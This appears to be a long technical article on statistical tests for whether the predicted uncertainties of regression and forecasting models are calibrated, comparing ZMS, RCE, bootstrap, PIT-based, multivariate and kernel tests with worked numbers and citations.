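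*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2025) calls the ratio of squared error to σ² the SE Var Ratio and also interprets it for single predictions, where a value of 1 means that σ² equals the squared error. However, a single ratio is weak evidence, because even with a perfect σ and Gaussian errors it is below 0.45 half the time.

### The chi-square test

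If the errors are Gaussian as well as unbiased, n × ZMS is the sum of the squares of n standard normal variables and follows a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom. That distribution has mean n and variance 2n, so ZMS has mean 1 and standard error √(2/n). With 400 outcomes, the standard error is 0.071, and a two-sided 5% test accepts any ZMS from 0.866 to 1.143.

The running example's ZMS of 1.44 is 6.2 standard errors above 1, while the shortfall in coverage is at most 4.8 standard errors at any single level. A calibrated model would reach 1.44 about once in 50 million test sets. (This is more often than a Gaussian would give, because the chi-square distribution has a longer upper tail.) The ZMS test detects the understatement 99.9% of the time, compared with 97% for the count at the 95% level. It also estimates the size of the understatement slightly better. A ZMS of 1.44 from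 400 outcomes implies that the errors are between 1.12 and 1.29 times as large as stated.

The table compares the two tests at other sample sizes, again for unbiased Gaussian errors. The last two columns give the understatement that each test detects 80% of the time.

| Held-out outcomes | ZMS accepted by the chi-square test | Detectable with ZMS | Detectable with the 95% count |
|---|---|---|---|
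| 40 | 0.61 to 1.48 | 35% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.74 to 1.30 | 21% | 31% |
| 400 | 0.87 to 1.14 | 10% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.91 to 1.09 | 6% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.97 to 1.03 | 2% | 3% |

### The mean z-score

A model's predicted uncertainty can match the scatter of its errors even if its predictions are too high or too low on average. For a calibrated model, the mean z-score has an expected value of 0 and a standard error of 1/√n, which is 0.05 with 400 outcomes.

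Suppose that σ correctly describes the scatter of 400 Gaussian outcomes, but every prediction is too low by 0.3σ. Coverage at the 95% level falls only to 94.0%, about one standard error, because fewer misses below the intervals partly offset the extra misses above them. ZMS rises to 1 + 0.3² = 1.09, which is 1.3 standard errors above its target. The mean z-score moves to 0.3, which is six standard errors from zero. The coverage count therefore rejects this model about one time in seven and the chi-square test about one time in four, while the mean z-score rejects it practically always.

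The standard error of 1/√n assumes that σ is right, so that the z-scores have a standard deviation of 1. In the running example their standard deviation is larger, so this test would find a bias 10% of the time when there is none. Using the observed standard deviation instead, as in an ordinary t-test, fixes this. No version of the test detects biases that cancel, such as predictions that are too high for half the cases and too low for the rest.

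ZMS equals the variance of the z-scores plus the square of their mean, so it can equal 1 for biased predictions if σ is too large for the scatter. In the first section's example of predictions that are all 3 units too low, the z-scores have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.64, so ZMS is 0.6² + 0.64 = 1.

Something similar happens with real models. *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (Pernot, 2024) lists the mean z-scores for nine published data sets. One consists of 5,000 neural-network predictions of logP, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in oil rather than water. Its mean z-score is −0.26, twenty standard errors below zero, but its ZMS is 0.97, which passes the test.

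Pernot's earlier papers tested the variance of the z-scores, which should also be 1 for an unbiased model. In the later ones, Pernot prefers ZMS, partly because a modeller may intend σ to cover bias as well as scatter, and partly because small groups of cases rarely have a mean error of exactly zero. These are reasonable grounds for testing ZMS, but they don't justify leaving out the mean z-score, which takes one more line to report and would have revealed the bias in the logP predictions.

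### ZMS inside the log-likelihood

Many papers report the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL), the training loss described in the first section, instead of ZMS. Averaged over a test set, it is

NLL = ½(ZMS + mean of ln σ² + ln 2π).

The outcomes enter this formula only through ZMS, so for a given set of stated σ, testing the NLL is the same as testing ZMS. Setting ZMS to 1 in the formula gives the expected NLL of a calibrated model with those σ. Pernot points this out because other researchers had treated the NLL as a score without a reference value. In the running example, the NLL is 0.22 above its reference, whatever the individual σ are. The σ differ between models, so a model with a lower NLL does not necessarily have a ZMS closer to 1.

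Training on the NLL pushes ZMS towards 1. Multiplying every σ by a constant c divides ZMS by c² and adds 2 ln c to the mean of ln σ², so the NLL is lowest when c² equals the original ZMS. If a model can scale its σ freely, minimising the NLL on a dataset therefore gives a ZMS of 1 on that dataset.

### Errors that are not Gaussian

ZMS tests the size of σ, not the shape of the error distribution, so it can equal 1 even when the z-scores are not Gaussian. If every outcome lay exactly one σ above or below its prediction, with equal probability, the mean z-score would be 0 and ZMS would be exactly 1, but the Gaussian 50% intervals would contain none of the outcomes and the 95% intervals would contain all of them.

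*Microstructure-based Variational Neural Networks for Robust Uncertainty Quantification in Materials Digital Twins* (2025) checks whether z-scores follow a standard Gaussian, a test that can fail because σ is wrong or because the errors aren't Gaussian. The researchers who published the 33 materials data sets from the previous section also equated calibration with standard Gaussian z-scores. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions on the reliability*, objects that very few of those data sets would then count as calibrated.

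The shape does affect how much ZMS fluctuates. For a calibrated model, the standard error is √((κ − 1)/n), where κ, the kurtosis, is the average fourth power of the z-scores. A Gaussian has κ = 3, which gives the √(2/n) used above. A Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom has κ = 6, which raises the standard error with 400 outcomes from 0.071 to 0.112. The limits of the chi-square test are then only 1.2 to 1.3 standard errors from 1, so a calibrated model fails the test far more often than 5% of the time. With four degrees of freedom or fewer, κ is infinite and ZMS has no finite standard error.

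How much this matters depends on the application. *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty* (2025) predicts how much radio signals weaken between transmitter and receiver. Over more than 100,000 test samples, the average κ of its z-scores exceeds the Gaussian value by only 0.2 to 0.4, depending on the architecture, which would increase the standard error by less than 10%. In *Multi-Task Deep Learning for Surface Metrology* (2025), the excess is between 34 and 176 for the three main quantities, but those figures are for raw errors rather than z-scores, so some of the excess could come from combining cases with different σ.

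The usual remedy is the bootstrap, which estimates the fluctuation from the data. It draws n z-scores at random, with replacement, from the n observed, computes their ZMS, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives a 95% interval for ZMS, and the model passes if the interval contains 1. For RCE, the bootstrap draws each error together with its uncertainty. Pernot uses a version called BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated), which shifts the ends of the interval to allow for bias and skewness in the resampled values.

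An example in Pernot's 2022 work shows the bootstrap's advantage over the chi-square test. The example uses 1,000 errors simulated from a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled so that every σ is exactly right. The variance of the z-scores is 0.894. The chi-square test would reject this value because its lower limit for 1,000 outcomes is 0.914. The bootstrap interval runs from 0.8 to 1.0, so the model passes.

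Even here, Pernot's estimate of the standard error, 0.053, is below the 0.089 that the formula above gives with the true κ of 9. This sample happens to contain few extreme errors, so the estimates of both the variance and its standard error are too low.

### Nine data sets, two verdicts

Both tests follow from the same model, so they should agree. Pernot checked this on nine test sets from the literature, each with between 2,040 and 13,885 predictions of molecular and materials properties. Other researchers had already recalibrated all the uncertainties. The table gives each statistic with its 95% bootstrap interval, based on 10,000 resamples.

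| Data set and model | ZMS | RCE | Which tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, random forest | 0.96 (0.87 to 1.11) | 0.019 (−0.021 to 0.055) | both |
| Diffusion, linear regression | 1.12 (1.05 to 1.20) | −0.008 (−0.054 to 0.040) | RCE only |
| Diffusion, Gaussian process | 0.85 (0.78 to 0.93) | 0.099 (0.057 to 0.14) | neither |
| Perovskites, random forest | 0.89 (0.80 to 0.999) | −0.039 (−0.106 to 0.020) | RCE only |
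| Perovskites, linear regression | 1.23 (1.16 to 1.30) | 0.055 (−0.003 to 0.12) | RCE only |
| Perovskites, Gaussian process | 0.98 (0.85 to 1.15) | 0.092 (0.001 to 0.16) | ZMS only |
| Molecular energies, neural networks | 0.97 (0.94 to 1.01) | −0.26 (−0.68 to −0.001) | ZMS only |
| logP, smaller training set | 0.93 (0.87 to 0.99) | 0.046 (0.008 to 0.077) | neither |
| logP, larger training set | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.08) | −0.013 (−0.072 to 0.027) | both |

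The tests give different results for five of the nine. In three of those, the difference is marginal because one end of an interval misses its target by about 0.001. The difference is clearer for the two linear regressions. For perovskites, the errors are about 11% larger than stated according to ZMS, but 5.5% smaller according to RCE.

The tests agreed on only 14 of the 33 later data sets. The comparison slightly favours ZMS, because those sets had been recalibrated by minimising the NLL, which pushed ZMS towards 1 but had no comparable effect on RCE.

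### Why a few large uncertainties distort RCE

RCE weights each squared z-score by σ², so a few predictions with very large σ can largely determine its value. Suppose 396 of 400 predictions have σ = 1 and four have σ = 20. Those four get 80% of the weight in RCE, compared with 1% in ZMS, which weights all squared z-scores equally. If the errors are Gaussian, the ratio in RCE then fluctuates as much as it would with about six outcomes of equal σ.

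Pernot tested this explanation by removing the predictions with the largest σ, up to 10% of each data set, and recomputing both statistics. ZMS always stayed within its original interval, but RCE left its interval for the two linear regressions and the molecular energies. With the top 5% removed, the two tests agreed noticeably better on those three sets. Agreement did not noticeably improve on the perovskite predictions of the random forest and the Gaussian process, where the errors themselves have very heavy tails.

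Pernot isolated the effect by simulating 1,000 calibrated data sets of 5,000 points each for every setting. Because the data sets were calibrated, a sound 95% test should pass 95% of them. With Gaussian ε and increasingly heavy-tailed distributions of σ², the ZMS test still passed 95% of the data sets, even in the most extreme setting, but the pass rate for RCE fell below 80%.

RCE also came out too high on average when the squared errors were very skewed, because it uses square roots. For a calibrated model, the ratio of mean squared error to mean variance averages exactly 1 for any set of σ, but its square root averages less than 1 because the ratio fluctuates. Pernot found no systematic bias in a version of RCE without the roots.

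ZMS and RCE can also disagree without any distortion by outliers. Suppose half the cases have σ = 1 and errors 20% larger than stated, and the other half have σ = 3 and errors 10% smaller than stated. ZMS is then 1.13 and RCE is +0.07, the same pattern as in the perovskite regression. ZMS mostly reflects the overconfident small uncertainties and RCE the underconfident large ones, so a clear disagreement is a reason to test small and large σ separately.

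Noise in σ also makes the tests disagree, this time by raising ZMS. Pernot considers predictions that are the mean of n repeated runs, with σ taken from the runs' spread. The estimated variance is right on average, so RCE still has a target of 0. But some estimates are much too small by chance, and dividing by them produces very large z-scores. For Gaussian runs, the squared z-scores average (n − 1)/(n − 3), which is 2 for five runs and 1.29 for ten.

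Pernot recommends this value as the target for small ensembles. One published set of binding energies, with five runs per prediction, has a variance of 120 instead of 2. The higher target is appropriate for testing whether the runs behave like independent draws around the truth. Someone who uses each σ as it stands needs the ordinary target of 1, because for that user a model that only meets the higher target is still overconfident.

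### Why bootstrap intervals become too narrow

Heavy-tailed errors make the bootstrap tests of ZMS and RCE reject too many calibrated data sets. In a second series of simulations, Pernot kept the distribution of σ² fixed and drew ε from Student's t distributions with fewer and fewer degrees of freedom. Both tests began to reject too often below six degrees of freedom, and at 2.1 they passed only 65% of the calibrated data sets instead of 95%.

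When the tails are heavy, rare, enormous values contribute much of the average of z². Most samples contain too few of these values, so their ZMS is below 1. Resampling can only reuse values already in the sample, so it can't show how large the missing ones might be, and the bootstrap interval is too low and too narrow. *Bootstrapping the Mean Vector for the Observations in the Domain of Attraction* (2015) cites a proof that the ordinary bootstrap of a mean is invalid for sufficiently heavy tails. For ZMS, this result applies to z-scores with an infinite κ.

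Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, finds that BCa intervals, too, often have coverage far below the nominal level when computed from samples of 2 to 20 values. The bootstrap t comes closer to the nominal level but gives long and erratic intervals.

Owen also quotes a rule of thumb that an ordinary 95% t interval needs about (5.66 × skewness)² values to reach at least 94% coverage. Squared Gaussian z-scores have a skewness of 2.83, so the rule requires about 256 outcomes. If the z-scores follow a Student's t distribution instead, it requires about 1,070 outcomes with ten degrees of freedom and about 6,300 with seven. With six or fewer, the skewness of the squared z-scores is infinite and no sample is large enough. The rule was not made for BCa intervals, but it breaks down at the same point as Pernot's simulations.

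### Skewness limits, and a ZMS of 820 that passed

Ordinary skewness is unreliable when tails are heavy, so Pernot screens data sets with a more robust measure, β_GM. This is the mean minus the median, divided by the average distance from the median. It lies between −1 and 1, and is 0 for a symmetric distribution and 0.64 for squared Gaussian z-scores.

From the simulations, Pernot proposes two limits for β_GM. RCE is suspect if β_GM exceeds 0.6 for the stated variances σ² or 0.8 for the squared errors. ZMS is suspect if β_GM exceeds 0.8 for the squared z-scores. Six of the nine data sets exceed at least one limit, but only two exceed the limit for squared z-scores, which supports Pernot's preference for ZMS. However, that same limit ruled out 16 of the 33 later sets in the previous section's comparison, so ZMS is often unreliable too.

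Pernot calls these limits indicative because they depend on the distributions used in the simulations. They also come from samples of 5,000. For a test with 400 outcomes, a more direct check is to simulate calibrated errors with tails like those observed and count how often the bootstrap passes them.

Without such screening, one of the 33 sets passed the bootstrap test despite a ZMS of about 820, which would mean errors almost 29 times as large as stated. The set contains 5,905 predictions of elastic properties. Pernot traces the high ZMS to five outlying errors, which made the bootstrap interval so wide that it included 1. A resample omits any given outcome 37% of the time, so ZMS varies greatly between resamples when a few outcomes contribute nearly all of the sum.

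The same set has an RCE of 0.09, which suggests slight underconfidence. The two values are compatible only if the extreme z-scores belong to predictions whose σ is far below the set's average. ZMS is as sensitive to very small σ values as RCE is to very large ones. In a test with 400 outcomes, a single σ that is 100 times too small adds about 25 to ZMS on average.

Sorting the squared z-scores reveals such cases. For 400 Gaussian z-scores, the four largest squares make up about 8% of the sum. If the four largest in the test data make up most of the sum, the analyst should examine those four predictions before accepting the test result.

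## Testing the whole predicted distribution

A coverage count tests a predictive distribution at one level, and ZMS tests only its standard deviation. The PIT value u = F(y) gives the outcome's position in the whole predictive distribution, so testing whether the PIT values are uniform checks every level at once. However, this test is usually less sensitive to a particular fault than a test designed for that fault.

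### Reading a PIT histogram

The 10%, 20%, ..., 90% quantiles of a predictive distribution divide it into ten slices. If the distribution is right, the outcome is equally likely to fall in each slice, whatever the distribution's mean, width or shape. The PIT value shows which slice the outcome fell in (0.37 means the fourth), so a ten-bin histogram of PIT values counts the outcomes in each slice. For a correct model, the histogram is flat apart from noise. With 400 outcomes, each bin's count then has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 6.

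When σ is too small, too many outcomes land in the outer slices and the histogram is U-shaped. In the running example, the expected counts from either end to the middle are 57, 40, 36, 34 and 33. When σ is too large, the histogram has a hump in the middle. A slope is a sign of bias. If the predictions are too low, the outcomes lie high in their predicted distributions and the bars rise to the right.

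Heavy tails can make these shapes misleading. Suppose σ is exactly right but the errors follow a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom. The expected counts, from the outermost bins inward, are then 29, 31, 40, 48 and 52, which looks like underconfidence. The outermost bins hide the very large errors, which show up only in the most extreme PIT values. About five of the 400 values lie below 0.001 or above 0.999, compared with fewer than one expected if the errors were Gaussian.

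The choice of bins can also affect the result. *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit* (Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari, 2021) plots the same 250 random values in two histograms. Every bar stays within its 95% limits when there are 20 bins, but some fall outside when there are 50.

Pearson's chi-square test turns the histogram into a single decision. It adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the bins and compares the sum with a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are bins. With ten bins and 400 outcomes, it detects the fault in the running example about 90% of the time. *Two-stage residual learning for calibrated uncertainty in solar irradiance forecasts* (2026) uses 1,000 bins, which is possible because about 16 outcomes fall in each, but with 400 outcomes most of those bins would be empty.

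### Folded PIT values and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

Folding a PIT value u around 0.5 gives v = |2u − 1|, which is 0 for an outcome at the predicted median and close to 1 for an outcome far into either tail. An outcome lies in the central interval with nominal level p exactly when (1 − p)/2 ≤ u ≤ (1 + p)/2, or equivalently when v ≤ p. The share of folded values up to p is therefore the coverage at level p, so the empirical cumulative distribution of the folded values is the coverage curve.

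The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest vertical gap between an empirical cumulative distribution and the diagonal. Valentin applies it to the folded values, with the approximate critical value

√(ln(2/α) / (2N)),

where α is the significance level and N the number of outcomes. For a 5% test this is 1.36/√N.

In the running example, the largest expected gap is 0.088. With 400 outcomes, the critical value is 0.068 and the test detects the fault roughly 96% of the time. With 100 outcomes, the critical value doubles to 0.136 and the test usually misses the fault, although the chi-square test of ZMS would still detect it about 75% of the time.

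Without folding, the excess of low PIT values and the excess of high PIT values appear as two separate gaps of 0.044 each, both below the critical value for 400 outcomes. An unfolded KS test would need about four times as many outcomes for its largest gap to stand out as clearly as it does in the folded test. The common practice of running a standard KS test on raw PIT values is therefore a weak way to detect a wrong σ.

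### Is one joint test better than counting at many levels?

The KS test's critical value takes into account the overlap between coverage counts at different levels. Valentin argues that this makes the test strictly more powerful than a set of coverage counts with a Bonferroni correction, but that doesn't follow, because the two methods also distribute their tolerance differently across the levels.

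The KS test allows the same gap at every level p, while a binomial count allows a gap proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. The one-sided versions compare as follows for 365 outcomes and 18 levels.

| Nominal level | Shortfall the KS test allows | Shortfall Bonferroni allows |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.064 | 0.073 |
| 95% | 0.064 | 0.032 |

The KS test is stricter than the corrected count only at levels between about 27% and 73%. At the 95% level, the KS test would accept coverage as low as 89%, while the corrected count would reject anything below about 92%. In Valentin's own weather example, the one-sided folded test accepts a forecaster that the separate counts reject at high levels.

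Neither the corrected counts nor the KS test is better in general. With 400 outcomes and ten levels, they detect the running example about equally often. Valentin also cites a case that favours the KS test, with errors 10% larger than stated, 100 outcomes and nine levels. The largest expected gap in that case is 0.046, a third of the critical value, so both methods miss the fault in most test sets and the advantage has little practical use. For someone who relies on 95% intervals, the counts are the better choice.

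A third method combines the advantages of both. Säilynoja and colleagues draw a band around the diagonal whose width at each point comes from the binomial distribution, so it narrows towards the ends. To make the whole band hold 95% of the time, they

1. simulate many sets of N uniform values,
2. find, for each set, the most extreme binomial tail probability anywhere along its curve, and
3. choose the pointwise significance level that only 5% of the simulated sets would violate.

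This accounts for the real correlation and keeps the tails strict. They recommend plotting the difference from the diagonal, because otherwise the band is too narrow to see when there are many outcomes.

### Tests that give the tails more weight

Several other tests of uniformity address the KS test's weakness in the tails. The Anderson-Darling test squares the gap at every point t, divides the square by t(1 − t), and averages the results over the whole curve. The division gives more weight to the ends, where a correct model's curve fluctuates least.

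In *A powerful goodness-of-fit test using the probability integral transform of order statistics*, Covington and Miller (2025) took distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 with a local excess or shortage of values, simulated 100,000 data sets of 200 values from each, and counted rejections at the 5% level.

| Test | Excess at the edges | Shortage at the edges | Excess in the middle | Shortage in the middle |
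|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson-Darling | 84% | 53% | 39% | 21% |
| Neyman-Barton | 77% | 81% | 54% | 33% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 19% | 11% | 59% | 38% |
| Cramér-von Mises | 22% | 15% | 43% | 20% |

A test given the true distribution would almost always have detected each of these departures, so all four tests leave a lot of room for improvement. Covington and Miller's test, PITOS, sorts the values and, for thousands of pairs, checks where one value lies given the position of the other. It did much better than the other four tests on these distributions, but slightly worse than all of them except the KS test on distributions that were close to uniform everywhere.

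The Neyman-Barton test deserves more use in calibration checks because it is sensitive to the two most common faults. It combines the average of u, which changes when predictions are biased, with the average of (u − ½)², which changes when σ is wrong. In the running example, the second average is expected to lie 4.6 standard errors above its target. This is close to the 4.8 for the best single coverage count but below the 6.2 for ZMS.

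A test can also put too much weight on the tails. *Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values* (2017) explains that dividing the KS gap by its standard error at each point and taking the maximum makes the test much more likely to reject in the tails than near the median. In *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation*, Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman (2013) instead recommend the Berk-Jones statistics, which convert the position of each sorted value into an exact tail probability and use the smallest one.

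The tails of the unfolded PIT scale contain outcomes far below and far above the prediction. After folding, all of those outcomes have values near 1, and values near 0 come from outcomes very close to the predicted median. An Anderson-Darling test of folded values therefore puts half of the extra weight it gives the tails on near-perfect predictions, which few users worry about.

### How much bias folding hides

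Folding discards the sign of the error, so it removes most of the evidence of bias. For the earlier model whose predictions are all 0.3σ too low, the largest expected gap is 0.119 for the unfolded PIT values and 0.022 for the folded ones. With 400 outcomes, only the test on the unfolded values is likely to reject.

The one-sided folded test can detect bias, although Valentin calls it "effectively blind to bias" and regards this as an advantage when only the width of the intervals matters. Valentin also says that bias pushes the folded values towards 0, the underconfident side. It actually pushes them towards 1, because a shifted distribution has less probability inside an interval centred on the prediction, which lowers coverage. With a bias of one σ, the largest folded gap is about 0.21, which even 100 outcomes would usually reveal. With 400 outcomes, the expected gap reaches the critical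 value at a bias of about half of σ. With 10,000, the critical value is only 0.014, and even the bias of 0.3σ shows up as slight overconfidence.

If predictions are biased and σ is too large, the two errors can cancel in a folded test. For the first section's model, with predictions 3 units too low and a stated σ of 5 instead of 4, the folded curve stays within 0.02 of the diagonal at every level, while the unfolded curve is off by as much as 0.27. A folded test should therefore be used with either an unfolded test or the mean z-score.

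### PIT values that depend on each other

All these critical values assume independent outcomes. Forecasts several steps ahead violate this assumption even when their predicted distributions are correct. For example, the errors of three-day forecasts made on Monday and Tuesday both depend on unexpected changes on Wednesday and Thursday. An ordinary KS test would therefore reject good multi-step forecasts too often. To allow for this dependence, *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) requires independence only between PIT values at least as many steps apart as the forecast horizon.

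*Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) is an example of thorough testing for one-step forecasts. It tests whether the PIT values are uniform in four ways (KS, Anderson-Darling, chi-square, and a test of skewness and kurtosis) and tests separately for correlation between successive values. It also uses Berkowitz's test, which checks mean, variance and first-order correlation together.

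Cross-validation has the opposite effect, making the usual tests reject too rarely. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each outcome helps determine the forecasts for all the others, so the PIT values vary less than independent ones would. If the model simply predicts the average of the other outcomes, for example, the errors sum to exactly zero, and the test data can never show an overall bias. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, prove that this dependence is not negligible in finite samples and that its strength depends on the model's complexity. Their alternative test computes a p-value for each PIT value and combines these p-values with a formula that allows for dependence.

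### Forecasts that are not a single Gaussian

The PIT argument does not require a Gaussian. If a model predicts a Student's t distribution, its PIT values come from that distribution's cumulative function. The scale s in that function is smaller than the standard deviation, which is s√(ν/(ν − 2)) for ν degrees of freedom. Suppose the prediction has a mean of 20, a standard deviation of 3 and ν = 4, and the outcome is 27. The scale is 3/√2, or 2.12, and the PIT value is 0.985. Mistakenly using 3 as the scale would give 0.960.

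A heavier-tailed family can describe real errors better than a Gaussian. Küppers and colleagues found that the position errors of a common object detector, Faster R-CNN, resemble a Cauchy distribution far more than a Gaussian. A Cauchy distribution has no finite variance, so the ZMS test can't be applied to it, but the PIT value can still be computed as ½ + arctan((y − m)/γ)/π for an outcome y, median m and scale γ.

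For a mixture, such as an ensemble whose members each predict a Gaussian, F is the weighted average of the members' cumulative distributions. Replacing the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance changes the forecast, and the new forecast can fail a test that the mixture passes. A mixture's central intervals can also contain outcomes where its predicted density is low. If a model gives equal weight to N(18, 1) and N(22, 1), an outcome of 20 has a folded PIT value of 0 and so counts as a hit at every level, although the predicted density there is only about a quarter of the density at 18.

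When a model only produces samples, the PIT value is the share of samples at or below the outcome. With S samples it can take only S + 1 values, and the bands of Säilynoja and colleagues allow for this. Forecasts that give a single value positive probability need a different adjustment. If a rain forecast gives 70% to "no rain", every dry day would have a PIT value of exactly 0.7. Gneiting and Resin, as well as Pion and Vazquez, define a randomised PIT value that spreads those days evenly between 0 and 0.7.

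The previous section's tests also work for non-Gaussian continuous forecasts if each PIT value u is converted to a normal score, ζ = Φ⁻¹(u). For a Gaussian forecast, ζ is the ordinary z-score. For any correct continuous forecast, ζ follows N(0, 1) exactly, so the mean of ζ² has the same chi-square limits as ZMS. If the predicted distribution has the correct heavy tails, this avoids the bootstrap's problem with heavy-tailed errors, because the conversion maps large errors to ζ values typical of a normal distribution.

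### Several outcomes at once

Many models predict several numbers together, such as the horizontal and vertical position of an object, with a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ. The multivariate counterpart of the squared z-score is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

d² = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ).

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ rescales the errors and removes their correlations. Let D be the number of outcomes per case. If the model is correct and Gaussian, d² is the sum of the squares of D independent standard normal variables, so it follows a chi-square distribution with D degrees of freedom. Engineers who build tracking filters call d² the normalized estimation error squared (NEES). Its average over N cases, divided by D, is the ANEES, which should equal 1, like ZMS. The chi-square test for N × D × ANEES has N × D degrees of freedom.

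The chi-square cumulative distribution turns each d² into a PIT value. With one outcome, this equals the folded value v, the probability that a standard normal variable lies closer to zero than z does. The chi-square PIT value is therefore already folded, and Valentin's procedure folds it a second time. The second fold sends outcomes much too close to the prediction to the same end of the scale as outcomes much too far away. Underconfidence would then look like overconfidence in a one-sided test.

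Testing the distribution of d² is much safer than testing only its average. In *Weaknesses of the ANEES and New Calibration Measures for Multivariate Predictions*, Walker, Reith-Braun and Hanebeck describe an estimate of a single quantity that is off by three standard deviations and has a stated variance ten times too large, yet its ANEES is 1, the ideal value. They recommend always adding a KS test of the d² values. In this example, the test's largest expected gap would be 0.32, well above the critical value of 0.19 for their 50 samples.

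Even the full distribution of d² misses a lot, because d² reduces a vector to a distance. Suppose a model predicts two outcomes with σ = 1 each and no correlation, but the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The average d² is still 2, so the ANEES is 1. The largest expected gap in a KS test is 0.03, and the critical value falls that low only with about 1,900 outcomes. Even with that many, the test could not show whether the predicted correlation or the predicted variances were wrong, because uncorrelated errors with variances of 1.5 and 0.5 would give exactly the same distribution of d².

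Walker and colleagues' own proposal, the generalized uncertainty calibration error (GUCE), compares the average stated covariance matrix with the average of the error products, entry by entry, within groups of cases. This would reveal the missing correlation, but it detects bias less reliably than their experiments suggest. In their two-outcome example, the second prediction is biased by 1.5, and its stated variance is 3 when the true variance is 1. The mean squared error is then 1 + 1.5² = 3.25, so the two matrices differ by only 0.25 in a single entry, and a stated variance of 3.25 would remove that difference.

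### Pre-ranks: choosing which error to look for

In the example with the unstated correlation, checking the average of the two outcomes exposes the problem. The model implies a variance of 0.5 for this average, but the true variance is 0.75. Errors in the average are therefore 22% larger than predicted, slightly worse than in the running example and easy to detect with 400 cases.

A pre-rank function converts a vector of outcomes into one number. The analyst applies it to the observed vector and to many samples from the predictive distribution. The share of samples that score at or below the observation is a PIT value. A correct forecast gives uniform PIT values for every pre-rank function, and each function is sensitive to different faults.

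*Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization* (Laajil, Zhalieva and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them in simulations. In the main simulation, the outcomes were ten correlated Gaussian variables, and each forecast consisted of 20 samples from a distribution with a deliberate fault.

| Pre-rank | Number it computes | Faults it largely missed |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | one of the outcomes | errors in the joint covariance |
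| Location | average of the outcomes | changes in the directions of greatest variation |
| Scale | variance across the outcomes | shifts of the mean |
| Dependency | how much neighbouring outcomes differ, relative to their variance | errors in the mean or variance alone |
| Highest density region | predicted density at the observation | errors in the joint covariance |
| Principal component | observation projected on a direction of greatest predicted variation | none of those tried |

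For a Gaussian forecast, the predicted density always falls as d² grows, so the highest-density pre-rank is equivalent to the Mahalanobis check. The table entry for this pre-rank confirms the weakness described above.

Laajil and colleagues devised the principal-component pre-rank themselves, and its good results need two qualifications. First, the sign of a principal direction is arbitrary. Unless the software fixes it, a constant bias produces a U shape instead of a slope and looks like overconfidence. Second, directions estimated from only 20 samples partly fit random variation in those samples. The samples then spread more along these directions than new observations would, so a correct forecast looks slightly underconfident. When the model outputs Σ directly, computing the directions from Σ is better.

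Faults of this kind seem to be common on real data. Desobry, Zhalieva and Ben Taieb (2025), in *Enforcing Calibration in Multi-Output Probabilistic Regression with Pre-rank Regularization*, trained neural networks that output mixtures of multivariate Gaussians on 18 data sets with 2 to 16 outcomes per case. They measured the average absolute gap between the PIT curve and the diagonal, and simulated 50,000 sets of uniform values to find what gap a perfect model would have. After a correction for multiple tests, the deviation was significant for every pre-rank and data set. Some of the data sets are very large (the largest has over 400,000 training examples), and a significant deviation on those may still be small.

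Both papers then add the gap to the training loss as a penalty. For six of the 18 data sets, Laajil and colleagues report that the penalty reduced the gap from between 0.061 and 0.114 to between 0.020 and 0.050, with no systematic loss of accuracy. The penalty targets only the pre-rank chosen for training, so anyone checking such a model should use a different one.

### Kernel tests of the forecast and the outcome together

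All the tests so far pool cases with different forecasts, so opposite calibration errors can cancel out. Auto-calibration is a stricter requirement that prevents this: among cases with the same predicted distribution, the outcomes must follow that distribution. Kernel tests check for auto-calibration without sorting cases into groups. They use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are, to give more weight to pairs with similar forecasts.

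A model is auto-calibrated exactly when pairs of a forecast and its real outcome have the same joint distribution as pairs of a forecast and a random draw from that forecast. A test by Widmann and colleagues, based on the squared kernel calibration error (SKCE), uses this equivalence to compare the average similarity among real pairs with that among simulated pairs. It rejects the model if the difference exceeds a limit obtained by bootstrapping. The averages have exact formulas for Gaussian forecasts with a Gaussian kernel, but many other models need computationally intensive simulation.

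Glaser, Widmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Scalable Score-Based Kernel Calibration Tests*, remove the need for simulated draws by using the score, which is the slope of the log-density. If Y has a smooth density with score s, then for any well-behaved function h,

E[s(Y)h(Y) + h′(Y)] = 0.

For N(μ, σ²), the score is −(y − μ)/σ². With h(y) = 1, the equation reduces to the condition that the mean error is zero, and with h(y) = y − μ, it reduces to E[z²] = 1, the condition checked by the ZMS test. The kernel test in effect checks a very large family of functions h at once, separately for different kinds of forecast. The score doesn't depend on the constant that makes a density integrate to 1, so the test also works for models that don't compute it.

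Glaser and colleagues tested the method on four synthetic Gaussian problems, with 100 simulated data sets per setting and 500 bootstrap samples each. The false rejection rate stayed near the intended 5%, although an estimate of that rate from 100 repetitions is uncertain by about 2 percentage points. In one problem, the true variance was 1 everywhere, but the model overstated it around one point in a three-dimensional input space. With 256 or more outcomes, the score-based tests rejected this model almost every time. With fewer outcomes, the SKCE tests rejected it more often than the score-based tests did. This ranking depends on having exact formulas for the SKCE averages. When Glaser and colleagues estimated those averages from two poorly tuned random draws, the SKCE test rejected correct models too often.

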